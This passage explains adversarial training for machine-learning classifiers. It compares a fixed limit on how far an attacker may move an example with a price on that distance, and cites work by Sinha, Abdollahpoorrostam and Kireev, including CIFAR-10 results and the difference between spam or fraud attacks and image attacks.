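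Suppose the loss rises by 0.2 per unit of distance for one example and by 2 per unit for another, and the attacker maximizes the loss minus a cost equal to the squared distance. The attacker then moves each example by half its slope, which is 0.1 for the first and 1.0 for the second, because moving further would add more to the cost than to the loss. A norm ball of radius 0.55 allows the same average distance, but the attacker would move both examples by 0.55. The squared-distance cost lets the attacker move examples further where the classifier is more sensitive, much as a spammer spends more on messages that bring a higher return.

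Sinha and colleagues started from a limit on the average cost over all examples, which allows the same kind of concentration. If the cheapest disguises for two messages cost 1 and 3, a limit of 2 on each message rules out the second disguise, but an average limit of 2 allows both. A guarantee that holds under the average limit therefore also holds under the same limit on each example, but not the other way round.

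They used a penalty mainly for computational reasons. Finding the worst point in a ball is NP-hard for many common neural networks. If the loss is smooth and the penalty is weighted heavily enough, the penalty grows faster than the loss can, so the attacker's problem has a single peak that a simple uphill search can find. On handwritten digits, their method matched or beat other forms of adversarial training against changes too small to notice, with at least 99% accuracy on unaltered digits. It did worse against attackers who could make large changes.

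Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues note that if the penalty for moving examples is high, the attacker hardly moves them, and training becomes almost the same as ordinary training. With a penalty weight of 100 instead of 1, the two examples above would move by only 0.001 and 0.01. Guaranteeing a single peak for a real network could require an enormous penalty weight. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, known upper bounds on an even simpler measure of sensitivity are around a million.

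Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues therefore used lower prices, accepted that the search might miss the worst attack, and looked for ways to improve it. They noticed that attacking each example separately can cost more than necessary. In one of their illustrations, two points move to new positions at squared distances of 11.0 and 25.6, a total of 36.6. Swapping the two destinations would produce exactly the same altered data with a total of only 28.0. An attacker who pays for distance should always make such a swap. Inside a norm ball, the swap saves nothing, because distance has no cost up to the limit.

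For each example in a batch, one of their methods tries the altered versions of the other examples. The other method trains a second network to produce the attacks and restricts its form so this waste can't occur. They tested the results on CIFAR-10 with attacks that could change an image by an L2 distance of up to 0.5.

| Training | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 93.1% | 0.2% |
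| Limit on distance, ordinary search | 90.1% | 50.3% |
| Price on distance, ordinary search | 90.1% | 48.9% |
| Price on distance, examples share attacks | 91.4% | 54.5% |
| Price on distance, attacks from a second network | 91.4% | 57.7% |

With an ordinary search, penalizing distance did slightly worse than setting a fixed limit on it. The improvement came from finding better attacks, so the table is weak evidence that penalties are better in themselves. It shows that a classifier trained against an attacker penalized for distance can do well against one with a fixed limit, since all the test attacks had the same radius. The better searches were also slower. The whole procedure took 659 seconds with the limit and 4,037 seconds with the second network.

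A limit also leaves part of the classifier undetermined. As García Trillos and García Trillos note, training in a ball does not penalize how a classifier labels points more than ε from all the data. Two classifiers can therefore do equally well on the training objective but label every such point differently. The difference would matter to an attacker who can move a point farther than ε.

### Balls that stand for unchanged meaning

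Anyone with a digital photograph can change every pixel for free, so it is odd to ask what changing one costs. Kireev and colleagues explain that image researchers limit the distance between the original and altered pictures so that the altered one looks the same to a person and keeps its original meaning. If someone repaints a panda until it looks like a gibbon, a classifier that labels it "gibbon" is right, and the attacker has achieved nothing.

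In the terms of the 2004 game, this is a limit on the gain. Every change is free, but the attacker gains from fooling the classifier only while the correct answer stays the same. This gain produces the same ball as the free-or-impossible cost, so the mathematics is identical. But the choice of ε now depends on how people see pictures rather than on the attacker's finances.

This justification doesn't apply to spam or fraud. A spam message is still spam however much it is reworded, so the filter is wrong to let it through at any distance from the original. Kireev and colleagues chose not to require their attacker's changes to be subtle. They ask why a defender should worry about a fraudster who alters a transaction from $200 to $201 but not about one who gets $2,000 past the detector, a change that is easy to notice but much more profitable.

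Even for images, a norm ball covers only some of the changes that preserve meaning. A photograph taken in fog shows the same animal as the clear version but can differ from it in almost every pixel. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also tested their classifiers on images with 15 kinds of damage, including blur, noise and weather effects. The network trained without attacks classified 81.9% of these correctly on average, and the one trained with a distance limit classified 79.9% correctly. The limit helped only when the damage was most severe, and then by less than 2 percentage points.
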